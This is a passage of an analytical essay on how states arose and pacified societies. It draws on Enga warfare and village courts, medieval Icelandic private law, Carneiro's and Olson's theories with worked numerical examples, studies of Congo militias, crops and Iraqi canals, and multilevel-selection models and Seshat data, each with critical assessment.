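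In 1990 young men adopted shotguns and semiautomatic rifles. Wiessner and Pupu's *Toward Peace* (2012) examines what followed, using records of 501 wars and 129 customary court sessions. Youths aged roughly 17 to 28 took control of the fighting from their elders. A University of Utah press release on the study, *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), reports that clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos" and that ambushes replaced pitched battles. When one elder tried to settle a dispute, armed young men told him his day had come and gone.

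| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010, out of a population of 400,000 to 500,000. That is about 50 to 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year, not counting other homicides. Clans began to end wars sooner, although the number of wars kept rising until about 2009. The share of wars with no more than five deaths rose from 23% in 1991–95 to 74% in 2006–10, and by 2010 and 2011 there were few wars, large or small.

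Wiessner and Pupu give much of the credit to village courts, in which local magistrates help the parties agree on compensation. In these intertribal courts, 98% of cases ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. Only 10% of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or jail. The rest either collapsed when witnesses stayed away or were taken by the parties to the intertribal court.

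The courts can't be the whole explanation. Parliament had created them in 1974, and a branch for settling tribal wars had existed since 1982, so both were in place during the worst of the killing. Peace came once people had had enough of fighting. Wiessner lists economic exhaustion first among the causes, followed by the courts and by Christianity, which gave people an ideology for making peace once they wanted it. Evans-Pritchard similarly found that the leopard-skin chief could end a feud only when both sides wished it over. The Enga magistrates also had the state's approval, so the peace was not entirely stateless.

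Wiessner and Pupu warned that the system might fail again as clans grew and people became less willing to pay for kinsmen they barely knew. In February 2024, gunmen killed dozens of men in a single ambush in Enga Province.

### Iceland: a verdict without a sheriff

Iceland had a far more elaborate system, with courts and written laws but no police. According to legend, its settlers left Norway because they would not live under King Harald Fairhair. Gjerpe, in *Iron Age Norway* (2025), argues that feuds helped keep societies like theirs stateless, because a man who let others order him about lost honour and invited further attacks. He also mentions signs that stateless Norway was more violent than the more state-like Denmark of the same period.

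From about 930, a few dozen chieftains shared power in Iceland. A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, lend or leave to his heirs. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one. The chieftains made laws and appointed judges at the yearly assembly, the Althing, but no official enforced the judgments.

The thirteenth-century *Hrafnkel's Saga* shows how a dispute over a killing could go. A shepherd named Einar rides a stallion that the chieftain Hrafnkel has sworn to let no one else ride, and Hrafnkel kills him. Einar's father, Thorbjorn, asks for compensation. Hrafnkel offers to support him for life, but Thorbjorn wants arbitrators to set the terms. Hrafnkel refuses because arbitration would treat the two men as equals.

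Thorbjorn is too poor and weak to sue Hrafnkel, a chieftain, so he transfers his claim to his nephew Sam, who knows the law. Sam summons Hrafnkel to the Althing, where one chieftain after another declines to help Sam, until two brothers from the other side of the country agree. The brothers' men crowd around the court so tightly that Hrafnkel can't get near enough to plead his case, and the judges outlaw him. An outlaw lost his property and the protection of the law, so anybody could kill him without owing compensation.

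Hrafnkel goes home and carries on as before. To enforce the judgment, Sam has to hold another court, this one at Hrafnkel's farm, and confiscate his property. Sam and his allies drag Hrafnkel out of bed and take his farm and chieftaincy, but spare his life. Years later, Hrafnkel has new followers. He kills Sam's brother and takes the farm back, and he keeps it because Sam's old allies won't cross the country a second time to help.

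Much of the story may be fiction, but its author wrote for people who remembered the old procedure, and surviving laws describe the main steps. A poor man who had no hope of winning a claim himself could get a conviction by giving the claim to someone stronger. The conviction had effect only while someone had enough force to carry it out.

### The case for private law

The economist David Friedman, in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), used medieval Iceland as evidence that law can work with almost no state. In modern countries an official prosecutes a murderer, while the victim of a broken contract has to sue. In medieval Iceland the victim or his heirs brought every kind of case, so in this sense all Icelandic law was civil law.

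Friedman argues that even the strong had reason to obey the courts. The right to compensation was a kind of property, and a victim who could not enforce it could sell it or give it to someone who could, so attacking the weak was still risky. An outlaw who resisted a judgment by force gave everyone he injured a new claim against him, and his friends risked prosecution for helping him. Friedman adds that chieftains had to compete for followers, and one who protected his farmers badly could lose them to a rival.

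Another economist, Peter Leeson, has extended the argument to societies with bad governments. In a 2007 study of Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991, he compared 18 measures of welfare before and after the collapse and found that nearly all had improved. A state can therefore be worse than no state, but the study is weak evidence that clans can keep order as well as a decent government could, because Leeson's baseline is the dictatorship of Siad Barre. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis, whose work Moscona and colleagues draw on, described how Barre recruited lineage segments against his opponents in the 1980s, and how the opponents mobilized their own. Barre was using feuds on a national scale, though his government should have been suppressing them.

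Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticizes how modern anarchists have used Iceland, though he agrees that its people created and enforced law privately. The strongest evidence against the anarchist case is how the system ended. Competition between chieftains protected farmers only while there were many chieftains, and nothing stopped a rich family from acquiring one chieftaincy after another. From 1097 Icelanders also paid a church tithe, part of which went to church owners, many of them chieftains. These chieftains kept this income even if their followers left.

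By the early thirteenth century, about half a dozen families held most of the chieftaincies. A farmer whose whole district belonged to one family had no rival chieftain nearby to turn to. A victim with a claim against that family could sell it only to another great family, which might use it as a pretext for war. The families fought one another with armies of hundreds of men, and about a hundred died in the bloodiest battle, at Haugsnes in 1246.

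Friedman points out that this violence was modest in scale. He estimated about 350 violent deaths in some 52 years among perhaps 70,000 people, just under 10 per 100,000 a year and close to the American murder rate when he wrote. He counted men whom the sagas record as dying in battle or by execution, so his figure probably misses many ordinary killings. Even if it is right, it shows only that the wars were small, and poor farmers may no longer have been able to get justice from their chieftains. His claim that the system lasted about three centuries, longer than many states have, is better supported.

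Iceland's stateless system also had an outside enemy in King Hákon of Norway, who took leading Icelanders into his service and encouraged them to bring the island under his rule. Without his interference, the system might have lasted longer. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to pay him tax in return for peace, and royal officials soon replaced the chieftains. In parts of Europe, nobles could still feud lawfully for another two centuries.

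## How the first states arose: conquest, protection and taxation

None of Iceland's great families won their wars outright. If one had, its head would have had good reason to stop everyone else from raising an army, since any army could take away what he had won. In several theories, states began in roughly this way, when someone won a violent competition and then suppressed it to keep his winnings. Hobbes called such a state a commonwealth by acquisition.

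A theory of how states arose has to explain why they appeared so late and in so few places. Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) dates the first one to about 4000 BC, after people had lived in independent bands and villages for some two million years. Villagers in much of the world fought wars without ever forming a state, so war can't be the whole explanation.

### Valleys with no way out

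Carneiro began by rejecting theories in which villages gave up their independence by agreement. In one of these, farming automatically produced spare food, which freed some people for other work and led villages to unite. But Amazonian farmers grew no surplus even though they could have, as several tribes showed by growing much more manioc than they needed once European settlers wanted to buy it. Karl Wittfogel's theory was that farmers in dry regions merged their villages to build large irrigation works. Carneiro cited scholars who saw no sign that such works came before the first states in Mesopotamia, China or Mexico.

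His own theory starts with what happened to the losers of a war. In the Amazon basin, villages typically lay at least 10 or 15 miles apart, in forest that people could farm almost anywhere. They fought often, over revenge, women and prestige rather than land. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and live about as well as before. The victors had no way to keep it under their control, so war scattered villages and kept them independent.

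On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys shut in by mountains, desert and sea. Their villages grew and split until they had taken all the easily farmed land. People then built terraces and irrigated, but the population grew faster than the supply of fields, and villages began to fight over land. The losers had nowhere to go, and if the victors let them stay, they had to pay tribute, which meant growing more food than before. In this account, conquest produced the surplus that other theories had treated as the cause of the state.

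Some defeated villages also lost their independence, and the winners grew into chiefdoms. The chiefdoms fought each other until the strongest ruled its whole valley. Successful warriors governed the conquered land and became an upper class, while prisoners of war became servants and slaves. Kingdoms later took over several valleys, and eventually the Incas ruled all of Peru. The Incas often gained territory by threats, since their policy was to try persuasion before they attacked.

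The tribute a victor can take depends on how easily the losers can leave. Suppose a defeated village grows 100 baskets of food a year and could get the equivalent of 90 by moving away. A victor who demands more than 10 will lose his subjects. If there is no other land and the villagers need 60 baskets to survive, he can demand up to 40. Foragers who could leave to join relatives in another camp were like the villagers who could move, which helps explain why would-be masters got so little from them.

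Carneiro knew of places that didn't fit his theory. Along the Amazon, early European travellers found large villages close together and chiefs who ruled several of them, though forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind. He answered that the river's floods renewed a strip of exceptionally good land, and that defeated villages submitted to stay near it. He also borrowed an idea from Napoleon Chagnon, who had found that Yanomamö villages in the middle of an open forest were hemmed in by other villages. These central villages were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than outlying ones. These additions let the theory cover northern China and the Maya lowlands, which have no sharp natural barriers. They also make it harder to refute, because most places with good land and many people now count as closed in.

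Carneiro admitted that he had inferred the Peruvian sequence. According to *Early State Formation*, a commentary that rejects his theory completely, the populations of early states gathered only where wild food was uniquely abundant. Carneiro could accept much of this, since he thought the competition on Peru's coast had begun over fishing grounds. His first step is more doubtful, because independent villages seem to have rarely conquered one another, even where they fought constantly. In later work, he suggested that allied villages appointed a war leader who refused to give up his power when the war ended, which would make him an upstart whom his followers had failed to put down.

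### Why a bandit would settle down

Carneiro's theory explains why the losers stayed, but does little to explain why a conqueror would protect them. The economist Mancur Olson found an answer while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, including a large band led by a robber called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) calls a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit.

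A made-up example shows why a bandit who regularly robs the same farmers might treat them better than a passing robber would. Suppose the farmers would grow 100 sacks of grain if they could keep everything, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of the crop they expect to lose. If the bandit regularly takes a share t, they grow 100(1 − t) sacks and he gets 100t(1 − t).

| Share taken | Crop | Bandit gets | Farmers keep |
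|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robber who never expects to return takes all he can carry, and farmers who expect such robbers have no reason to plant. A bandit who settles in one place does best by taking half the harvest.

Now suppose four bandits live off the same farmers. When one bandit takes a larger share, the farmers plant less, but the other three bandits bear most of the loss. If the others take a total share s, a bandit who takes x gets 100x(1 − s − x) sacks, which is greatest when x = (1 − s)/2. When all four reason this way, each takes one fifth, the crop falls to 20 sacks, and each bandit gets 4. A bandit who drove out the other three would get 25 sacks, more than all four got together, so he could spend up to 21 sacks a year on keeping them away and be no worse off. The farmers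 would keep 25 sacks instead of 4.

Olson called this the first blessing of the invisible hand, after Adam Smith's phrase for the way self-interest can serve other people. A stationary bandit also has reason to forbid murder, because it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to pay for some public works. But he will spend much less on public works than his subjects would want. If he gets half of any increase in the crop, he will build a canal that costs him 10 sacks only if it adds at least 20. He will refuse one that adds 15, even though it would add more than it cost.

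Rulers who earn part of the income they tax have a reason to take less. In the example, a governing group that grew a third of the crop itself would do best with a 25% tax, and one that grew half or more would gain nothing by taxing the others for its own benefit. Olson used this reasoning to explain why a democratic majority would usually take less than an autocrat.

Olson thought agreement could not replace conquest in a large society. In a band of a few families, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, which may be enough to justify its efforts to secure them. In a population of a million, a person who tries to establish order bears all the risks of the attempt but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson made bands sound more peaceful than the Ju/'hoansi were, but his point about numbers helps explain why a coalition of the weak is harder to organise in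 a kingdom than in a band.

### When the bandit expects to leave

The bandit will hold back only if he expects to keep the land. Suppose he could seize the whole crop of 50 sacks at harvest, after which nobody would plant for him again. If his chance of keeping the land each year is p, a tax of 25 sacks a year brings him 25 + 25p + 25p² + …, or 25/(1 − p) sacks on average. This is more than 50 only if p is above one half. If he could also seize animals and tools worth another 50 sacks, p would have to be above three quarters.

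An insecure ruler who stays in one place may therefore still plunder like a roving bandit. Olson pointed to the many kings who had confiscated property, repudiated debts or debased their coins. He also thought subjects so often favoured hereditary monarchy because a king who expects his son to succeed him has reason to care about harvests he won't live to see. They favoured it even though a king's son is rarely the ablest man for the job. Rozov's definition of a state includes permanent offices filled by fixed rules rather than by kinship. These offices can keep an administration going when a ruler dies, but they don't make the next ruler care about the long term.

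In the Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted power more than revenue. A ruler who fears that rich subjects will overthrow him may prefer to keep them poor, and because he intends to stay, he has more reason than a roving bandit to control how they live. The objection is strong because Olson's result holds only if the ruler wants revenue and expects to stay long enough to collect it, and conquest doesn't guarantee either condition.

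### Tilly's protection racket

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compared rulers' protection to racketeering. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. He argued that governments often fit this definition because they provoke some of the foreign wars they claim to protect their subjects from, and because their own demands can be the greatest threat to people's livelihoods.

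Tilly divided a ruler's use of force into four activities. War making is fighting rivals outside his territory, and state making, in a narrow sense, is eliminating rivals inside it. Protection is dealing with his supporters' enemies. Extraction is collecting the men, food and money that the other three require. In this scheme, pacification comes mostly from state making, and a ruler may pacify his territory simply because armed rivals there hinder tax collection.

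In Tilly's idealised sequence, a lord wins enough wars to dominate a territory, but needs more soldiers and money to keep winning. To collect them, he must destroy, buy off or absorb the local strongmen who had been collecting for themselves. This leaves him with tax offices, courts and police, as well as lenders who want him to stay in power. He can then fight larger wars. A state can form this way without anyone planning it.

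Taxes and debts often rose in wartime and stayed high afterwards. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income. The French crown's debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, or some eighteen years' revenue. Rulers also had to bargain with taxpayers. When subjects resisted strongly enough, rulers conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what their successors could do.

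Tilly took a simple model of the protection business from the historian Frederic Lane. A prince who spends 50 units on his armed forces and collects 75 in taxes keeps 25 as tribute. If one of his merchants pays 10 for safe access to foreign markets while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, the merchant has an advantage of 5. The merchant may therefore support the prince even though he knows he is being overcharged.

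Tilly summed up his argument as "War makes states", and scholars call this general view the bellicist theory. He admitted that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", though he based the argument on long historical work on Europe, especially on France after 1600. The theory fits less well outside Europe. Miguel Centeno, in *Blood and Debt* (2002), argued that the wars of nineteenth-century Latin America mostly left governments in debt, because they could borrow abroad and tax trade at the ports without building an administration that reached the countryside. War seems to strengthen a state only when its rulers must, and can, raise the money from their own people. Tilly's kings also inherited laws, towns and a literate church, so his account better explains how existing governments grew than how the first ones began.

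### Taxing minerals in eastern Congo

Nobody can observe the first states forming, but armed groups in eastern Congo have recently had to decide whether to rob villages or govern them. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) studies what these groups did when mineral prices rose. An earlier version, *On the origin of states* (2015), describes how his survey teams worked with village elders and households in 380 war-torn areas to record which armed men had been there and when.

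He compared coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. Coltan is bulky, so miners can't hide it from a tax collector at the mine. When its price rose, armed groups settled at coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so a tax collector at the mine would miss most of it. When its price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money. They sold mining permits, taxed the villagers and set up administrations.

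The different responses to the two price rises are good evidence that armed men set up something like a government where they expect to be able to tax. If the groups had gone wherever there was most to steal, both price rises should have drawn them to the mines. Sánchez de la Sierra also found that people were better off with a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army. But these groups had modern weapons, sold to a world market and had seen a state's customs posts and permits before they set up their own. The study therefore supports Olson's account of a bandit's incentives but is weaker evidence of how anyone first thought of taxing.

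*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, examines a later episode in which the bandits could no longer expect to stay. A military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages they had been governing, and the rebels then plundered those villages. In the earlier example's terms, the operation had pushed p towards zero without disarming the men. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, reports that where the state negotiated with rebels instead, it avoided the plunder but lost legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A government that intends to replace a local protector therefore needs to be able to protect people from him afterwards.

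### Grain that a collector can seize

Cereals are easier to tax than cassava, much as coltan is easier to tax than gold. Cereals ripen at about the same time, and farmers have to store them to eat for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Grain also keeps well and is fairly easy to transport. Cassava can stay in the ground for many months and rots soon after harvest, so a tax collector would have to dig it up himself and eat it quickly.

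In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested whether this difference helped produce hierarchy. They used soil and climate to estimate how many more calories each society's land could yield from cereals than from roots and tubers. Comparing governments with the crops people actually grew could have confused cause and effect, because rulers might have forced people to grow cereals. Societies on land that favoured cereals had more levels of political authority, but higher productivity alone had no similar effect. A related pattern appeared after 1492, when crops crossed the Atlantic and changed what people in many regions could grow.

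These findings count against the idea that plentiful food was enough to create rulers. However, much of the evidence comes from societies that ethnographers described in recent centuries, and these had often lived beside older states. The findings also fit two explanations of why farmers submitted: a ruler could take a share of their stored grain by force, or farmers might welcome a ruler who could guard it from robbers. The evidence is therefore more useful for identifying where rulers could live off their subjects than for judging whether the subjects wanted them.

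### Canals and cooperation

*The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, studies a case in which these explanations lead to different predictions. The rivers of southern Iraq changed course several times. When a river moved away, the land it left became less productive, so a ruler interested only in plunder should have found it less attractive. But the farmers there now needed canals too large for one household to dig, which gave them more reason to want a government that could organise the work.

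The three economists used archaeological records for small squares of land and found that areas were more likely to become part of a state, get canals and pay tribute after a river had shifted away from them. They conclude that early governments began as cooperation between extended households. Their finding revives part of Wittfogel's idea, which Carneiro had dismissed, and is the best evidence discussed here against the view that conquest explains every state.

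I don't think the river study rules out Olson's stationary bandit. He would also build a canal if it raised his taxes by enough, and once farmers depended on it, whoever controlled the water could cut off anyone who refused to pay. The study makes it likely that a need for public works helped some governments form, but it doesn't show how freely the farmers agreed to them, and the tribute is consistent with both explanations.

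In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sovereign would emerge among nine agents run by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Each day, an agent could farm, trade, rob or give something away, and an agent that gave in to a robber became its subordinate. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single superior. A later revision, covering 85 runs, reports that robbery fell from 39% of actions before this point to under 4% afterwards. The rules account for much of this result, though. Submission was permanent, subordinates could not resist their superior, and when a superior gave in to someone, all its subordinates went with it, so power could become more concentrated but hardly ever less. GPT-3.5 was also trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of kings and social contracts, and it may have reproduced Hobbes's story from that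 material. Dai and colleagues present the simulation as a thought experiment and warn against treating it as direct evidence about human societies.

### Paying armed men to keep the peace

Few early rulers had anything close to Olson's monopoly. They depended on lords who had their own soldiers and could have fought the ruler or each other. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that these lords kept the peace because each had privileges that he would lose in a war. One lord might have the right to a district's rents, and another might control a port. North and his coauthors call this arrangement the natural state, and they think most societies since the first states have lived under some form of it.

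Suppose two lords each draw 30 units a year from their privileges. If they fight, the damage leaves only 40 for the winner and nothing for the loser. With even odds, each can expect 20 from a war, so both prefer peace. If one grows strong enough to win four times out of five, he can expect 32 and will fight unless he gets a larger share. The weaker lord can expect only 8, so he should be willing to give up much of his 30 to avoid a war. Peace then depends on whether the two agree about who has become stronger, and on whether the stronger one can be trusted not to demand more later.

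Such a peace harms ordinary people by limiting who may trade. A port is worth more to the lord who controls it if nobody else may trade, so the coalition has to keep outsiders from competing with its members. Opening trade to everyone might make the society richer, but it might also remove the lords' reason not to fight.

Olson thought a similar balance could eventually limit the ruler. If no faction can defeat the rest, and their followers are too intermixed for each leader to rule his own territory, the leaders may agree to share power. His main example is England after 1689, when the victors accepted a parliament, independent judges and a bill of rights partly to protect themselves from one another. Several powers of roughly equal strength can sometimes limit a sovereign, although Hobbes had argued that only a greater power could.

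### People who got away

Rulers also had to stop their subjects from leaving. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott argued that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour, conscription and slavery. In the hills they moved their fields often and planted roots and tubers, which Scott thought they chose partly because these crops were hard for raiders to find and carry off.

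*Against the Grain* (2017) extends the argument to the first states. It suggests that city walls in Mesopotamia may have kept taxpayers in as well as enemies out, and that many subjects of an early state may have been better off after it collapsed. The hill peoples left few written records, so it is hard to know how many fled to the hills from states and how many came to trade or find land. But kings who repeatedly raided for captives and punished runaways evidently did not expect protection alone to make people stay.

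Scott's cases fit Carneiro's theory well, since the hills gave valley farmers an escape that Peru's coastal villagers lacked. They also qualify Olson's account, because farmers who prefer one settled bandit to several roving ones may still prefer to live where neither can reach them. Scott thought escaping to the hills had become very hard in Southeast Asia by about 1950, as roads, telephones and aircraft brought the hills within reach of governments.

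## Why large states spread: selection between competing societies

Five thousand years ago, states existed in only a few river valleys. By the time roads and aircraft reached Scott's hill peoples, states had taken nearly all the surrounding land. Olson's stationary bandit helps explain why a ruler might keep the peace among his subjects, but not why societies with such rulers replaced almost all the others.

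One explanation for the spread of large states is that they won wars against their rivals. A society that has stopped its members from robbing and fighting one another can put more food and men into a war than a neighbour of the same size that hasn't. If the more orderly society conquers its neighbour, or the neighbour copies its institutions to survive, its way of keeping order spreads. Theorists call this cultural multilevel selection. They argue that a norm or institution can spread because groups that have it outlast or absorb other groups, or because other groups copy it, even if pressures inside each group work against it.

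### Why a duke stays in the kingdom

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to modelling history, gives the example in *Multilevel Selection II* of a duke who would rather keep his province's taxes than send them to the king. If most of the dukes break away at once, the king cannot force them all back. But large states tend to beat small ones in war, so a duke who breaks away may lose his province to another state. Turchin thinks the size of states depends on the balance between the dukes' incentive to break away and the military advantage of large states.

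Suppose a province yields 100 units of tax and the king takes 40, leaving its duke 60. If the duke breaks away, he keeps all 100 unless a neighbour conquers him and takes everything. If the chance of conquest is q, independence is worth 100(1 − q) on average, so he stays when q is above 0.4. If the kingdom's enemies weaken and q falls to 0.2, the king can take no more than 20 without tempting the duke to leave, unless he can punish him for leaving. An outside threat therefore helps hold a state together, as fear of punishment does under Hobbes's sovereign. A world government would face no outside threat, so it would have to keep its members from leaving by other means.

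In France, the balance shifted both ways. The Romans conquered some 300 Gallic tribes, made each one a district, and grouped the districts into about 60 larger units that roughly matched the old tribal confederations. When Charlemagne's empire collapsed in the ninth century, it split into kingdoms, then duchies, then counties, and in places into the lands around single castles. Historians have counted at least 29 independent polities in France by the end of that century and 55 a hundred years later. The Capetian kings had to reunite the country almost castle by castle.

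*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) explains why states grow by joining smaller units. A person can keep track of only about 150 others, so a society whose members must all know each other can't grow much beyond a few hundred people. In a hierarchy, an official has to know only a superior and a handful of subordinates, and the society can grow by adding another level on top. In six historical empires, each tenfold increase in population came with roughly one extra level of administration.

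Societies have also often lost levels of organization. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many shrank because they failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area, but increases in complexity appear to have been more common than decreases.

### When a costly custom can spread

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1972 makes the balance more exact. Take a custom that helps a society but costs the people who follow it, such as turning out to fight when others stay at home. Let c be what a follower loses compared with a neighbour who ignores the custom. Let b be the rise in a society's average success, costs included, when the share of followers goes from nobody to everybody. In the simplest case, the custom becomes more common overall if

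b × V_B > c × V_W

where V_B measures how much societies differ from one another in following the custom, and V_W measures how much people differ within them. In the table, half the societies have the first share of followers and half have the second.

| Share who follow the custom | V_B | V_W | The custom spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | b is more than 24 times c |
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | b is more than about 0.56 times c |

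Half of all people follow the custom in both rows, but in the first row the societies are so alike that competition between them can do little to change how common it is. Genetic differences between neighbouring groups are usually small because people move and marry across the boundary. Customs can still differ, because newcomers often adopt the local ones or suffer for ignoring them. This is the main reason some researchers who doubt that group selection shaped human genes still think it shaped institutions.

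An authority that punishes people who stay at home reduces c, so the custom spreads more easily, but somebody has to pay for the authority.

In *Multilevel Selection Is a Productive Theoretical Framework*, a reply published by ProSocial World, Turchin uses the equation to predict that large states should arise where very different peoples meet and fight often. He reports an excellent match with the history of 500 BCE to 1500 CE. His other example is monogamy. A law that limits each man to one wife suppresses a form of competition within the group. It goes against the interests of the rich men who usually make the laws, but most people live in countries that ban polygamy. Some anthropologists think monogamous societies outcompeted the rest, while others explain the custom by its advantages to individual families.

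### How quickly groups disappear

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how fast this kind of selection could work. They used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea, where about 2% to 31% of groups disappeared every 25-year generation, depending on the region. Most of these groups had survivors, who usually fled to relatives or allies, so a group's customs could disappear even though most of its people lived.

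The table gives the calculated time that a custom would take to spread from 10% of groups to 90% at such rates. The calculation assumes that the custom protects a group completely and that surviving groups split to replace those that disappear.

| Groups without the custom that disappear per generation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5,400 years |
| 10% | 1,000 years |
| 20% | 500 years |
| 31% | 300 years |

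Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a single custom would typically need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group extinction, so this process can't explain faster changes. The Enga, one of the peoples they studied, later made their wars much less deadly in about fifteen years, and no clan had to disappear for this to happen. A society can also copy a successful neighbour far more quickly than it can replace one.

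### Three thousand years on a grid

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated competition between societies in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the map into 100 by 100 km squares and recorded whether each had farming and how mountainous it was. At the start, every farming square was an independent society. Societies attacked their neighbours, and larger and better organised ones were more likely to win and annex a square. Mountains helped the defenders.

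Each square could have institutions that help strangers cooperate, such as a bureaucracy or a shared religion. These made a society stronger in war and less likely to break up as it grew. They were also a burden to maintain. The model represents this by making a square much more likely to lose such an institution than to gain one, so they would become rare in a long peace. War could spread them because a conquered square sometimes took on its conqueror's institutions, and this happened more often when the conqueror had better military technology. The modellers introduced that technology along the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where horse warfare developed, and let it spread from square to square.

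They then compared the results with historical maps by counting how often each square had belonged to a large state. The model explained 65% of the variance in the historical pattern. A version that left out the effect of spreading military technology explained only 16%.

This second version removed the spread of weapons but kept the wars. A run without war would have shown little, because societies in the model can grow only by conquest. The simulation therefore can't show whether societies might have merged peacefully. It is also compared with maps of where large states stood, which don't record the burdensome institutions that are thought to have held those states together.

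*Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler analysis and found much the same geography. How long a region had practised agriculture and how far it was from the steppe predicted where large societies developed. Together, the two studies are good evidence that horse warfare helped produce large states, but weaker evidence that the winners won because of their institutions.

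### Seventeen explanations and one database

Seshat, a historical database, collects records of how past societies were organised internally, which lets researchers test the role of institutions more directly. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used its data on 373 societies in 35 regions to test 17 possible causes of complexity. The study measured a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was, including whether it had professional soldiers, full-time bureaucrats, judges and courts. The researchers then tried more than 100,000 combinations of factors to find which best predicted each measure a century later.

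The joint spread of iron and cavalry had by far the strongest effect on all three measures. Productive farming and a long history of farming also helped. The range of a society's weapons and armour, which stood in for the threat from its neighbours, predicted hierarchy and specialised government but had a weaker effect on size. The researchers found no consistent effect of public works, trade, class divisions or belief in punishing gods.

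Irrigation and cereal crops did no better, which appears to conflict with the studies of Iraqi canals and taxable grain in the last section. But those studies mainly examined how government began, while most of the Seshat data concern later growth. Seshat's cereal measure is also crude, since it records only whether a society's main crop was a cereal or a root.

Turchin and colleagues argue that cavalry helped large states form, and not the reverse, because stateless herders invented mounted warfare and empires such as China had trouble getting enough horses. In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. They also point to Hawaii, where Kamehameha I used Western weapons to unite islands that several chiefs had ruled. Guns did not unite the Enga, perhaps because no single leader controlled the supply.

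People invented mounted warfare only once, however, so the many societies that later adopted it are not independent tests of its effect. Something else that spread across Eurasia in the same centuries could account for part of that effect, although the study tested several alternatives, including money and writing.

The study also has no measure of violence within societies, which is a more basic problem for anyone interested in pacification. Turchin and colleagues decided against Weber's definition of a state, partly because premodern states often didn't try to monopolise force or did it badly. Their findings suggest that threats from outside led to larger societies with more officials and courts. The findings don't show whether those officials stopped people from killing one another, and the courts in Iceland were unable to do so.

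Critics have also questioned how Seshat's researchers turn patchy evidence into codes. In 2019 members of the project reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on counting cases with no evidence as cases without such gods, which the project had done for more than half of its cases. The project members retracted the paper in 2021.

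In the 2022 study they handled gaps by running the analysis with a range of plausible values. This method is better, but it cannot make up for poor evidence, and they acknowledge that they need many more cases from Africa and the Americas. Few independent checks exist. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which rely on Seshat.

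### Is conquest a kind of selection?

In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues that explaining the rise of states by selection only gives ordinary history another name. He thinks we could just as well say that steel-belted tyres replaced polyester ones by "tire selection". Natural selection explains how blind copying errors can build up over many generations into something that looks designed, and Pinker argues that the rise of states lacks every part of this process. Rulers design their institutions on purpose, and we judge a state's success by its power or territory, not by how many copies it leaves. The Roman Empire prevailed through its own conquests, not by leaving more descendant empires than its rivals.

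Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who models cultural change, replied that these models never required blind errors or exact copying. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, an early landmark in the field, contains 38 models, half of which allow any amount of error when people copy a trait. Henrich treats group selection as a form of accounting that separates changes within groups from changes between them. Researchers could often describe the same process by following individuals alone, but the calculation would be much harder.

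Henrich's reply deals with the mathematics better than with the history. In the 2013 simulation, a conquered square can copy its conqueror's institutions. In Gaul, however, the Romans built their administration on the existing tribes, and traces of the tribal map lasted until the French Revolution. Conquest put the tribes under one ruler without making each of them a copy of Rome. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes the related point that the members of a society can come to depend on one another completely without the society reproducing in Darwin's sense.

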